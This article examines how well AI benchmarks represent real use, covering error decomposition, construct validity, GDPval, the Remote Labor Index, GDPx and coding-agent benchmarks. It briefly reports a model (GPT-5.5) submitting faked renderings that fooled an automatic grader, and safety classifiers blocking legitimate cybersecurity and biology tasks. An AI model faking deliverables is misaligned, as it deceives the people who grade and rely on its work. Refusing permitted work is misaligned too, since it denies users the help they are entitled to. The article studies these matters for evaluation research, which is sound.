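# Representativeness and over-specification in benchmark design: how closely an AI test should follow real use

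## What a benchmark score is meant to predict

An AI benchmark is a standard test with three parts: a set of tasks, a grader that marks the work on each task correct or incorrect, and a score, usually the share marked correct. The grader may be a person, another AI model or a program that compares the answer with a stored one. It can also be a program that runs software tests on the model's code, as in the coding benchmark SWE-bench, where the tasks are real bug reports and feature requests. Reiter, in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, rates SWE-bench as the best of its kind. *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, adopts a definition that also requires a community of researchers to have taken up the dataset and metric as a shared way to compare methods.

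Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers, buyers and governments use them to compare systems. Hardly any of these readers care about the test tasks themselves. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) points out, for example, that users and policymakers use a mathematics benchmark only to estimate whether a system can do the mathematics needed to file taxes or price insurance. A score therefore serves as a prediction of how well a system will handle requests outside the test. The prediction fails if the test tasks differ from the requests people will bring, or if the grader's standard of correct work differs from what those people need.

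### Basic terms

The *target use* of a benchmark is the population of requests, with their relative weights, on which the score is meant to predict performance. *Traffic* is narrower and means the requests that users actually send to a deployed AI product. A company planning a new service has a target use but no traffic yet. Benchmark developers often leave the target use unstated. Reuel and colleagues' 46 quality criteria include describing use cases and explaining how readers should and should not interpret a score.

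*Representativeness* is how closely a benchmark's tasks match the target use in type, wording, context and relative weight. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a small failure of representativeness in the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The contest forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A language model's AIME score would not predict its performance on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers, because language models handle larger numbers worse.

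An *over-specified request* is a benchmark prompt that states more of the goal, context or solution than real users state. A customer might write "parcel never came, want my money back", while a test author might supply the order number, the delivery date, the relevant clause of the refund policy and the action to take. An *over-specified grader* is a check that requires details the request does not state and the user does not need, such as the words "five to seven business days" in every refund reply. An over-specified grader produces *false rejections* (correct work marked as wrong), while a lax grader produces *false acceptances* (inadequate work marked as correct). A grader can be strict without being over-specified. When the user has asked for a particular format, for example, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, count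 an answer in another format as a true failure.

A benchmark's *difficulty*, meaning how often models fail its tasks, is separate from how well it represents real use. Very hard legal questions could faithfully represent a law firm's work, while easy ones might not represent anyone's. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, estimates difficulty separately, using a statistical model that assigns each question its own difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the estimated difficulty for 22 language models was only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels. Humans and models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong even for humans.

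*Contamination*, the presence of benchmark tasks or solutions in a model's training data, inflates the score even when the test matches the target use perfectly and the grader makes no mistakes. Benchmark designers usually guard against it by keeping the tasks secret, but this doesn't make the tasks more like real requests. In July 2026 NIST announced a testing programme with datasets that model developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

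### The representativeness error and the grading error

Let x stand for a type of request, p(x) for its weight in the target use, and u(x) for the true success rate, meaning the share of such requests that the model handles as the user needs. The model's usefulness on the target use is then a weighted average:

V = Σ p(x) u(x)

The benchmark has its own weights. Write q(x) for the share of benchmark tasks that belong to type x, and s(x) for the success rate that the grader reports on them. The score is:

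B = Σ q(x) s(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ q(x) u(x), which is the score that a perfect grader would have reported on the same tasks, splits the gap between score and usefulness into two sums:

B − V = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] u(x) + Σ q(x) [s(x) − u(x)]

The sum containing q − p is the *representativeness error*, which is zero when the benchmark mixes request types in the same proportions as the target use. The sum containing s − u is the *grading error*, which is zero when the grader reports the true success rate on every type.

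The wording of a request is part of x. A terse complaint about a missing parcel and a fully documented one are different request types, even if the right action is the same for both. Suppose a model resolves 80% of the terse complaints and 95% of the documented ones, and the benchmark contains only documented ones. With a perfect grader, the score would be 95%, which is correct for the requests tested, but users almost never send requests of that type. Over-specification therefore adds to the representativeness error when it is in the request and to the grading error when it is in the grader.

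This example, with invented numbers, shows how the two errors combine. A customer-support assistant receives three kinds of request, and its benchmark has the same number of tasks for each.

| Request type | p | u | q | s | (q − p)u | q(s − u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1/3 | 0.95 | −0.348 | 0 |
| Refunds | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1/3 | 0.60 | +0.067 | −0.067 |
| Legal complaints | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1/3 | 0.70 | +0.113 | +0.100 |
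| Whole test | 1 | V = 0.885 | 1 | B = 0.75 | −0.168 | +0.033 |

The assistant handles 88.5% of the target use properly but scores 75% on the test, a gap of 13.5 percentage points. The mix of tasks lowers the score by 16.8 points because legal complaints, the assistant's weakest area, make up a twentieth of the target use but a third of the test. Grading errors raise the score by 3.3 points. Their net effect is small only because overly strict grading of refunds partly offsets overly lenient grading of legal complaints.

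Because the errors partly cancel, fixing only one of them can move the score further from the truth. With a perfect grader and the same tasks, this benchmark's score would fall from 0.75 to 0.717, further from the actual usefulness of 0.885. The size of the grading error also depends on the benchmark's weights, so it changes if a tester reweights the same results to match the target use.

The graded success rate, s, combines two kinds of mistake. If r is the share of correct work that the grader rejects and a is the share of inadequate work that it accepts, then s = u(1 − r) + (1 − u)a. On refunds, a grader that never accepts bad work must reject a quarter of the good work to bring 0.80 down to 0.60. On legal complaints, a grader that never rejects good work must accept half of the bad. The figure for order status looks perfect, but it is weak evidence that the grader is accurate, because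 a grader that rejected 2% of the correct replies and accepted 38% of the inadequate ones would also produce 0.95.

Inaccurate scores can still show which of two systems is better if the error is about the same for both, but the errors can differ enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose a rival assistant succeeds on 85% of order-status requests, 80% of refunds and 70% of legal complaints. Its usefulness is 0.83, below the original assistant's 0.885, but it would win the equally weighted test with a perfect grader by 0.783 to 0.717.

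In image classification, model rankings have carried over to new test data better than scores have. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the field's best-known benchmark, by following the original collection procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same, and it also held on other image-classification datasets. Those datasets all pose one kind of task, so the stable ranking doesn't rule out a reversal like that of the invented assistants, which change places because one is strong on common requests and the other on rare ones.

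The formula assumes that the test tasks of each type are a fair sample of that type. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify inferring performance on new data of the same kind from a score: the test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Contamination breaks the independence of model and data. Its effect would appear in s − u even though the grader made no mistake, so s has to mean the rate the grader would report on fresh tasks. Chance in the choice of items also adds error, so NIST separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. That wider population still has the benchmark's mix, q, so adding more questions of the same kind narrows the error bars but doesn't change the representativeness error.

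Survey researchers have long used a similar division. *TED-On* (2019), a paper on data from online platforms, summarises their "total survey error" framework. Measurement errors are differences between a person's recorded answer and the true value for that person. Representation errors limit how well the result generalises from the people sampled to the target population. A poll can have either kind of error without the other, for example when it puts well-designed questions to an unrepresentative sample.

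### Construct validity

Before anyone can work out the weights and success rates on the usefulness side of the formula, someone has to decide what the test is about. That is simple for "refund requests at this company" but not for "reasoning" or "safety", so benchmark researchers have turned to a concept from psychological testing. A *construct* is the attribute that a test should measure, and *construct validity* concerns whether the test measures it. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), early testers called a test valid for whatever it predicted, and psychologists introduced construct validity in the 1950s for attributes that no single outcome can confirm.

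The term "validity" now applies to an interpretation of test scores, not to the test itself. The support benchmark in the example could be good evidence that one assistant handles legal complaints better than another but poor evidence of how many customers either will satisfy. Freiesleben and Zezulka turn this idea into a procedure. The evaluator states the inference that the score should support and lists the conditions under which it would hold, with more general claims needing more conditions. The evaluator then collects evidence for and against each condition and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

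*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also describes the two classic threats to construct validity. Under-representation means that the test leaves out part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something else. These correspond only loosely to the representativeness error and the grading error. For example, an over-specified request adds irrelevant help, which a psychologist would call construct-irrelevant variance. In the formula, it counts as representativeness error because the fault lies in the tasks and a perfect grader would not remove it.

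Zhu and colleagues draw a related distinction for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over several steps. *Outcome validity* holds when a passing grade means the system succeeded at the task, and *task validity* holds when a system can succeed if and only if it has the ability in question. Their most telling example is τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this. An agent that returned nothing passed those tasks and reached a success rate of 38%, higher than that of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues classify this as a flaw in task validity. In the formula's terms it is false acceptance, because an empty reply is no use to a passenger.

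In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the construct validity of many benchmarks, meaning whether they measure the concepts in their labels. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight whose results were saturated or too sensitive to formatting, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than a reasoning benchmark agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format (multiple choice, exact match or an AI judge) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, followed the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed other bias benchmarks, perhaps because its items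 also test reasoning. In one item, a short passage leaves open which of two people is strong, so the correct choice is that nobody can tell. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Some of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge may come from a general ability that improves a model's results everywhere, which Desai and colleagues did not remove from their analysis. The effect of format is harder to dismiss, and it is a problem for Kearns's hope that many imperfect benchmarks of the same ability will together give a good estimate because their faults average out. Faults that differ between benchmarks do average out, but a fault that comes with a shared format does not.

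Evaluators also cannot find such faults by repeating the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed 141 items from a safety benchmark and traced 43.8% of the variance to the panel of three judges, so adding judges would make the scores more stable. But evaluators would still need evidence from outside the benchmark to tell whether the judges are right and whether the items cover the construct.

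### A review of 445 benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark authors deal with these matters in practice. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened the titles and abstracts, which left 522, and a team of 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each article, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire on what the authors claimed to measure, where they got the tasks, how they graded them and what they concluded.

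Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a plain-language question. Partly real tasks, such as real people's shopping errands on a mock website, appeared in 32.3%, and representative tasks, such as exam-style science questions, appeared in 36.9%. Constructed tasks, which nobody would bring to a model outside a test, appeared in 40.7%, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. An example is reading invented conversations and saying what each participant believes. The percentages overlap because a benchmark could fall into several categories.

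Benchmark designers often took tasks from datasets because they were readily available. This convenience sampling was the only method in 12.3% of cases and part of the method in another 27.0%. Designers sampled randomly from a defined space of tasks in 17.1% of cases.

These percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was lowest on these two questions, at 31.7% for the realism of tasks and 37.8% for the sampling method, compared with an average of 68.1% across the questionnaire. The corpus also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The finding that complete real-world tasks were a small minority would hold despite considerable disagreement between reviewers, but the exact share of constructed tasks might change.

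Of the benchmarks, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored one. This is harmless for multiple-choice letters but risky when the answer is a sentence. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was said to measure appeared in 53.4% of the articles. The most direct evidence would be a comparison with results from a more realistic setting, such as comparing performance on medical exam questions with performance in supporting doctors at work. The reviewers found such a comparison in 23 articles and judged another 119 benchmarks realistic enough in themselves.

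## Which usage a benchmark should represent

The weights p(x) in the formula for usefulness depend on what "real usage" means, which data alone cannot determine. It may mean the requests people send most often, the requests worth the most money, the requests where a mistake does the most harm, or the work people would delegate if models could do it. A benchmark that closely matches one of these can match the others poorly.

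### Four kinds of target use

The two invented customer-support assistants show how much the choice matters. Suppose the company's staff also spend much of their time claiming money back from couriers for lost parcels. Nobody sends this work to an assistant yet, and both assistants would do it badly. The first three sets of weights in the table cover only requests that customers already send, while the last covers everything the staff do.

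| Request type | Original's success rate | Rival's success rate | p by frequency | p by money at stake | p by harm from mistakes | p by staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Refunds | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Legal complaints | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Courier claims | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
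| Usefulness of original | | | 0.885 | 0.535 | 0.443 | 0.470 |
| Usefulness of rival | | | 0.830 | 0.735 | 0.711 | 0.510 |

The original assistant is better when usage is measured by frequency, but the rival is better by every other measure because it handles legal complaints well. Each assistant's success rates stay the same across the measures, so the change in ranking comes entirely from p.

Weighting test items by how often each task occurs suits a company that wants to know what share of its users' requests will go well, but it concentrates the test on a few kinds of task. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used a dataset that matches over four million prompts sent to Anthropic's chatbot Claude with occupational tasks. Just over half of the usage fell on 100 of the 35,014 tasks. A test of a thousand items drawn in proportion to that usage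 would have more than 500 items on those 100 tasks and fewer than 500 for the other 34,914. The weights also reflect one product's traffic, and request patterns differ even among coding products.

Weighting by economic value requires a monetary value for each request. One proxy is the wage a person would earn for the same work, although a wage measures the cost of the work rather than the value of the result. Weighting by harm means multiplying how often a request occurs by how much damage a failure does. A plain success rate is poorly suited to this because it counts a vague answer and a dangerous one as equal failures.

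The work that people would delegate to a better model is the hardest population to observe. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) calls data on AI use a lagging indicator, since electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. The data probably also underrepresent requests that current models handle badly, because users have little reason to keep sending them. Testers therefore have to estimate what people would delegate from the work that they do now.

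### The argument for close tracking

The case for matching a benchmark closely to real use has three premises: a score should predict how well a model will handle some population of requests, success on one kind of task does not reliably carry over to another, and testers can sample the population. If all three hold, testers should draw their tasks from that population instead of inventing tasks or borrowing exam questions. They can take extra examples of rare requests and reweight the results afterwards, as long as they know how common each kind of request is in the population.

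A test designed to diagnose a specific weakness benefits from being artificial. For example, a developer who suspects that a model loses track of who knows what in a conversation can write short artificial stories in which only that varies. Real requests mix several difficulties, so a failure would not show which one caused it.

Measures of progress are another exception. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It works out how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on more than one, and a model earns a higher index by doing well on the harder ones. This lets researchers compare models released years apart, even when every new model scores near the maximum on the older tests. The index can show whether models are improving without having a target use. But a buyer who uses it to forecast how a model will handle their own requests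 does need the first premise, and then has to decide which requests the benchmark should represent.

### The common factor across benchmarks

The second premise conflicts with a good deal of statistical evidence. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all the others, a single hidden variable, called a *common factor*, can account for most of the variation in their scores. A narrow, cheap test might then rank models almost as well as a carefully sampled one.

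Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component accounted for 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. However, the same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge. This is weak evidence that the two abilities are independent, because some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models.

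Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that other benchmarks do not. The data covered 12 benchmarks on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. Four of them imitate professional or agentic work: GDPval, the command-line test Terminal-Bench and two relatives of τ-bench. Complete scores were available for 96 model configurations, each consisting of one model at one reasoning setting.

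Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. By a rule set before the analysis, the four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Zhu then hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%.

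That small improvement is clear with linear prediction methods and disappears with tree-based ones, which fit the data worse. It also appeared when Zhu predicted the eight other benchmarks, so it isn't a sign of a special ability for paid work. The 77% may overstate how well exam-style tests predict the work benchmarks, because the eleven predictors always included the other three work benchmarks. Zhu did not test how well the eight other benchmarks alone predict the four work benchmarks.

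Part of the common factor reflects the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes correlations up. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. A buyer usually chooses between models of about the same age, so the high correlations are less reassuring for that choice than they look.

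Correlations between benchmarks also don't show how well models perform. Two benchmarks can rank models identically even if the best model scores 90% on one and 5% on the other. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives a similar real example from February 2026, when the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of complete freelance projects. Anyone deciding whether to hand over a piece of work to a model needs to know how likely it is to succeed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation sets for employees.

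Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but only in the deep world would the usual benchmarks predict success on a task that no developer has worked on.

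There is little evidence for choosing between them. In that analysis, one component captured about half the variance in benchmark scores, and a second was of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on the second component are good at operating computers and poor at vision and the hardest mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI takes this as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

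Success therefore carries over far enough for a narrow test to separate a strong model from a weak or much older one. The second premise still holds when a reader wants to choose between close competitors or to know how often a model will succeed at a particular kind of work. Desai and colleagues found that a shared score format predicts agreement between benchmarks, which adds to the doubt because requests outside a test have no score format.

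The third premise depends on what testers can sample. Privacy and other practical limits restrict traffic sampling, and the best-known attempts have sampled paid work instead.

### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval from the top down, starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector they chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that most of the work was digital. They had GPT-4o label each job's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, as digital or not. Digital tasks had to make up at least 60% of the job after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. The 44 occupations they selected together earn about $3 trillion a year.

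Professionals averaging 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work to compare against. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times, and experts in the occupation rated how representative it was, giving an average of 4.43 out of 5.

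Wages determine which occupations GDPval includes, but not how much each one counts in the score. Every occupation has the same number of tasks. In the public set of 220 tasks, which Patwardhan and colleagues used for their comparisons, a task worth $13 counts as much as one worth $4,114. Measuring the success rate for the average dollar of wages would require different weights.

Experts in the occupation grade the work without a stored answer. They compare the professional's work with the model's, both unlabeled, and judge which is better or whether they are equally good. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first round, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. This method doesn't penalize an unexpected but sound solution as an over-specified grader would, but it lets the experts' taste affect the results. Pairs of human experts agreed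 only 71% of the time, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. A general instruction to check its layouts and files, combined with some changes to the tools around the model, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", but about 3% of the losses were rated catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. If the target use is weighted by harm, that 3% could outweigh all the other results.

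GDPval differs most clearly from ordinary work in its requests, which are over-specified. Each prompt gives the full context, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in a real job it takes effort to work out the context and decide what to work on. To see how much the extra detail helped, they shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. They removed instructions on where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, and its main difficulty was working out the missing context.

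The experiment shows that the score depends on detail that an employee would often have to find alone. It doesn't show how much GDPval overstates success at real work, because the researchers wrote the short prompts too, and these may be vaguer or clearer than what a manager would write. It also tested only one model, from 2025, on an early version of the task set.

The second limitation Brand and Burnham see in GDPval is that each task comes with only the files it needs, while an office worker has to pick the right document out of many. They contrast this with APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law built by the company Mercor. In those tasks, the model works in a file system that contains duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about unrelated clients. But Mercor also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham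 could not tell how far this moved their content from the work those professions do.

Newer models score high on GDPval's public tasks, which may partly reflect familiarity with those tasks. Mercor has built an extended version and lists scores for five 2026 models on both. Claude Opus 5 scores 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the extended set, and Grok 4.6 scores 86.0% and 61.8%. The extended tasks may be harder, but a uniform increase in difficulty would not explain why Claude Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five on the public tasks (78.6%) and the highest on the extended set (65.3%). Even when a benchmark's tasks are carefully sampled, a different set of tasks can change the ranking of closely matched models.

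### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from individual past projects. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought the projects from people who had done them for pay, mostly through the freelance marketplace Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. Examples include architectural drawings, video animations and data dashboards. The 240 projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, which matches a random sample of Upwork jobs.

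A benchmark can match the market's working hours without matching its mix of work. The team judged 43 of Upwork's 64 categories suitable, and the final projects cover 23. They left out physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), projects that involve talking to the client, and work that a grader cannot easily view in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Brand and Burnham note that the set leans towards multimedia as a result. The choice of projects also depended on what freelancers were willing and allowed to sell, at an average of $41 each.

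Graders compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below a professional standard. Their graders agreed more than 94% of the time, but two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything.

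In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard, and in February 2026 the best score was 4%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on a July update from the Center for AI Safety, gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each reached about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

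Better models account for only part of this rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little suitable software. By July, agents had 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and a second agent that inspected the files as a demanding client would and sent faulty work back. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, according to 新智元. The percentage therefore measures a model together with its tools, time and budget. This is arguably the right thing to measure when the target use is delegated projects, if the buyer would use a similar arrangement.

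According to the July update, people also still do the grading because an automatic grader adjusted on older models overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a grader could detect that the pictures were fake only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

The index uses complete projects, so it is closer to a real transaction than GDPval, but its requests are also tidy. The freelancer who did the work supplied the brief and files, and the team checked that they contained everything necessary. Brand and Burnham find this more natural for freelance work, where a client hands over a package, than for an office job. They conclude that high scores on either benchmark would mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, not that whole jobs could run without them. Epoch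 AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls building complex benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate when whole jobs could run without people.

Freelance work is also changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November 2026, reports shifting demand for freelance services, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets for projects that involve AI. Projects collected in 2025 may gradually stop resembling what clients commission.

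### How much work the benchmarks cover

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, tries to measure how much of the economy benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover together. It uses 29 benchmarks and O*NET's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A language model read each benchmark prompt and tagged it with every O*NET task the prompt seemed to represent. Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts carried its tag.

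By this count the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%. At least one task is covered in 208 occupations, but none is covered in 6 of the 22 job families. Mercor combines the tags with estimates of how long Americans spend on each task and concludes that 90% of working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. Coverage reaches 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Lawyers' tasks have heavy coverage, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks, which are similarly exposed to AI, have almost none. *AI Agents for Human Work*, a related project, finds that agent benchmarks concentrate on programming, although 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

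Mercor calls its results provisional, and several of its choices lower the coverage figure. It included only agentic benchmarks on which models were not yet close to the maximum score, so tasks that models already do well may appear untested. It also limited the number of benchmarks in each job family, and leaving a benchmark out can only lower coverage. The shortage is so large, though, that much of it would probably remain with a longer list. Mercor also builds benchmarks and hopes to help fill the gaps it found. The 90% figure is a share of all American working hours, including physical work that nobody could send to a language model, so it is not an estimate of how many requests to AI systems lack a benchmark.

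Miller and Tang instead judged coverage by present use. They grouped tasks from a survey of Danish workers into six common uses: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information. They checked these groups against the 100 most frequent tasks in the Claude data. Then they matched each of about 20 benchmarks that developers report when they release models to the use it tests most directly. They rated each benchmark on five qualities, including whether its prompts resemble real conversation and whether it measures the time and effort a user saves. Only four of the six uses had a benchmark that they judged to fit well enough to compare leading models.

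Miller and Tang relied on their own judgement for the matching, and their usage figures come from a single product. They also wrote the example prompts for each task themselves. They could see from the logs how often people asked for help with a task, but not how people worded the requests, and a representative benchmark has to match both.

Mercor's weights and Miller and Tang's weights would lead to different benchmarks. Judged by hours worked, the concentration on programming seems to neglect almost all workers. But the maker of a coding assistant wants a benchmark to represent how its own product is used, so tests for court clerks would add nothing.

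### GDPx and the case against weighting by GDP

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx*, published in November by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that it is a mistake to build a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on an occupational list. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the sectors that gain most from the strongest models, not from the whole economy, so they think anyone tracking those models should test them in those sectors. GDPx covers eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading and AI systems that improve AI. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

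This objection applies to one set of weights, not to the argument that a benchmark should track real use closely. Kan and colleagues also want tasks from the places where people will use models, but they weight those places by expected AI revenue instead of current wages. Their case depends on a forecast that a benchmark score cannot confirm. If AI revenue spreads across insurance offices and local government, GDPx will have omitted a good part of the use it was meant to represent. A government that wants to know which workers AI will affect needs data on the omitted sectors regardless of the revenue forecast.

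GDPx also selects for difficulty. The best model scores 12%, and Kan and colleagues describe the expertise needed to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that current models solve less than a fifth of the time. A measure of progress needs hard tasks because they leave room for scores to rise. But because the tasks were selected for difficulty, the 12% score does not estimate how often a model would succeed at ordinary requests from a bank or a chip designer. Almost every model scores exactly zero in finance and law, so scores in those two domains cannot yet be used to rank models.

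The same results can serve two purposes if the domains are weighted differently. Some models scored lower overall because their safety classifiers, filters that block requests the developer considers dangerous, sometimes blocked tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those three domains. A security firm choosing a model should keep the blocked tasks in, because refusing its legitimate work is a real failure. A researcher who wants to know what the underlying models can do has good reason to use the second ranking, although it also leaves out the tasks the models did attempt in those domains.

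## How benchmark requests differ from what users ask

A benchmark can include the right kinds of task for its target use but word them in ways no user would. Researchers wrote the shortened GDPval prompts themselves, whereas studies of coding agents published in 2026 start from messages that developers typed while working. With these studies, we can separate three differences between benchmark requests and users' requests: how much information they contain, how they are worded, and how they unfold over a conversation.

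### Why benchmark requests carry so much detail

SWE-bench and its successors take their tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each task begins with an *issue*, a public bug report or feature request. The model gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project's files, called a *repository*, and changes the code. The change counts as correct if it passes all the *hidden tests*, which are automatic checks that the model can't see. The *resolve rate* is the share of tasks on which the model's change is correct.

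Real people wrote these issues, but they wrote for a project's maintainers, who are often strangers and may ignore a report they can't reproduce. A developer instructing an agent in their own project has less reason to explain and can correct a wrong guess a minute later.

Benchmark requests also become more detailed because of how researchers select and grade tasks. According to *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of SWE-bench, and discarded those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests, which left 500. Hidden tests also call functions by name, so they would reject a sound solution that used other names. FEA-Bench, a benchmark of feature requests, avoids this by supplying signatures (the names and inputs of the expected functions) and short descriptions, according to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks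 for Practice* (2026). SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks, adds a list of "Requirements" stating the behaviour that its tests will check, and sometimes the signatures too. Wang, Sun and colleagues note in *Asuka-Bench* (2026) that prompts in FrontendBench, an earlier web design benchmark, specify the internal names of page elements so that the tests can find them. The extra detail makes grading more reliable but makes the requests less like those of users, which in the earlier formula means a smaller grading error and a larger representativeness error.

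### What developers type to coding agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had agreed to log their work with an agent. These developers are early adopters, and about 69% of the data comes from one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. Creating new code and debugging, the two request types closest to what SWE-bench tests, together make up 24% of the prompts. Another 18% are questions about existing code, and 13% are routine operations in the version-control system git.

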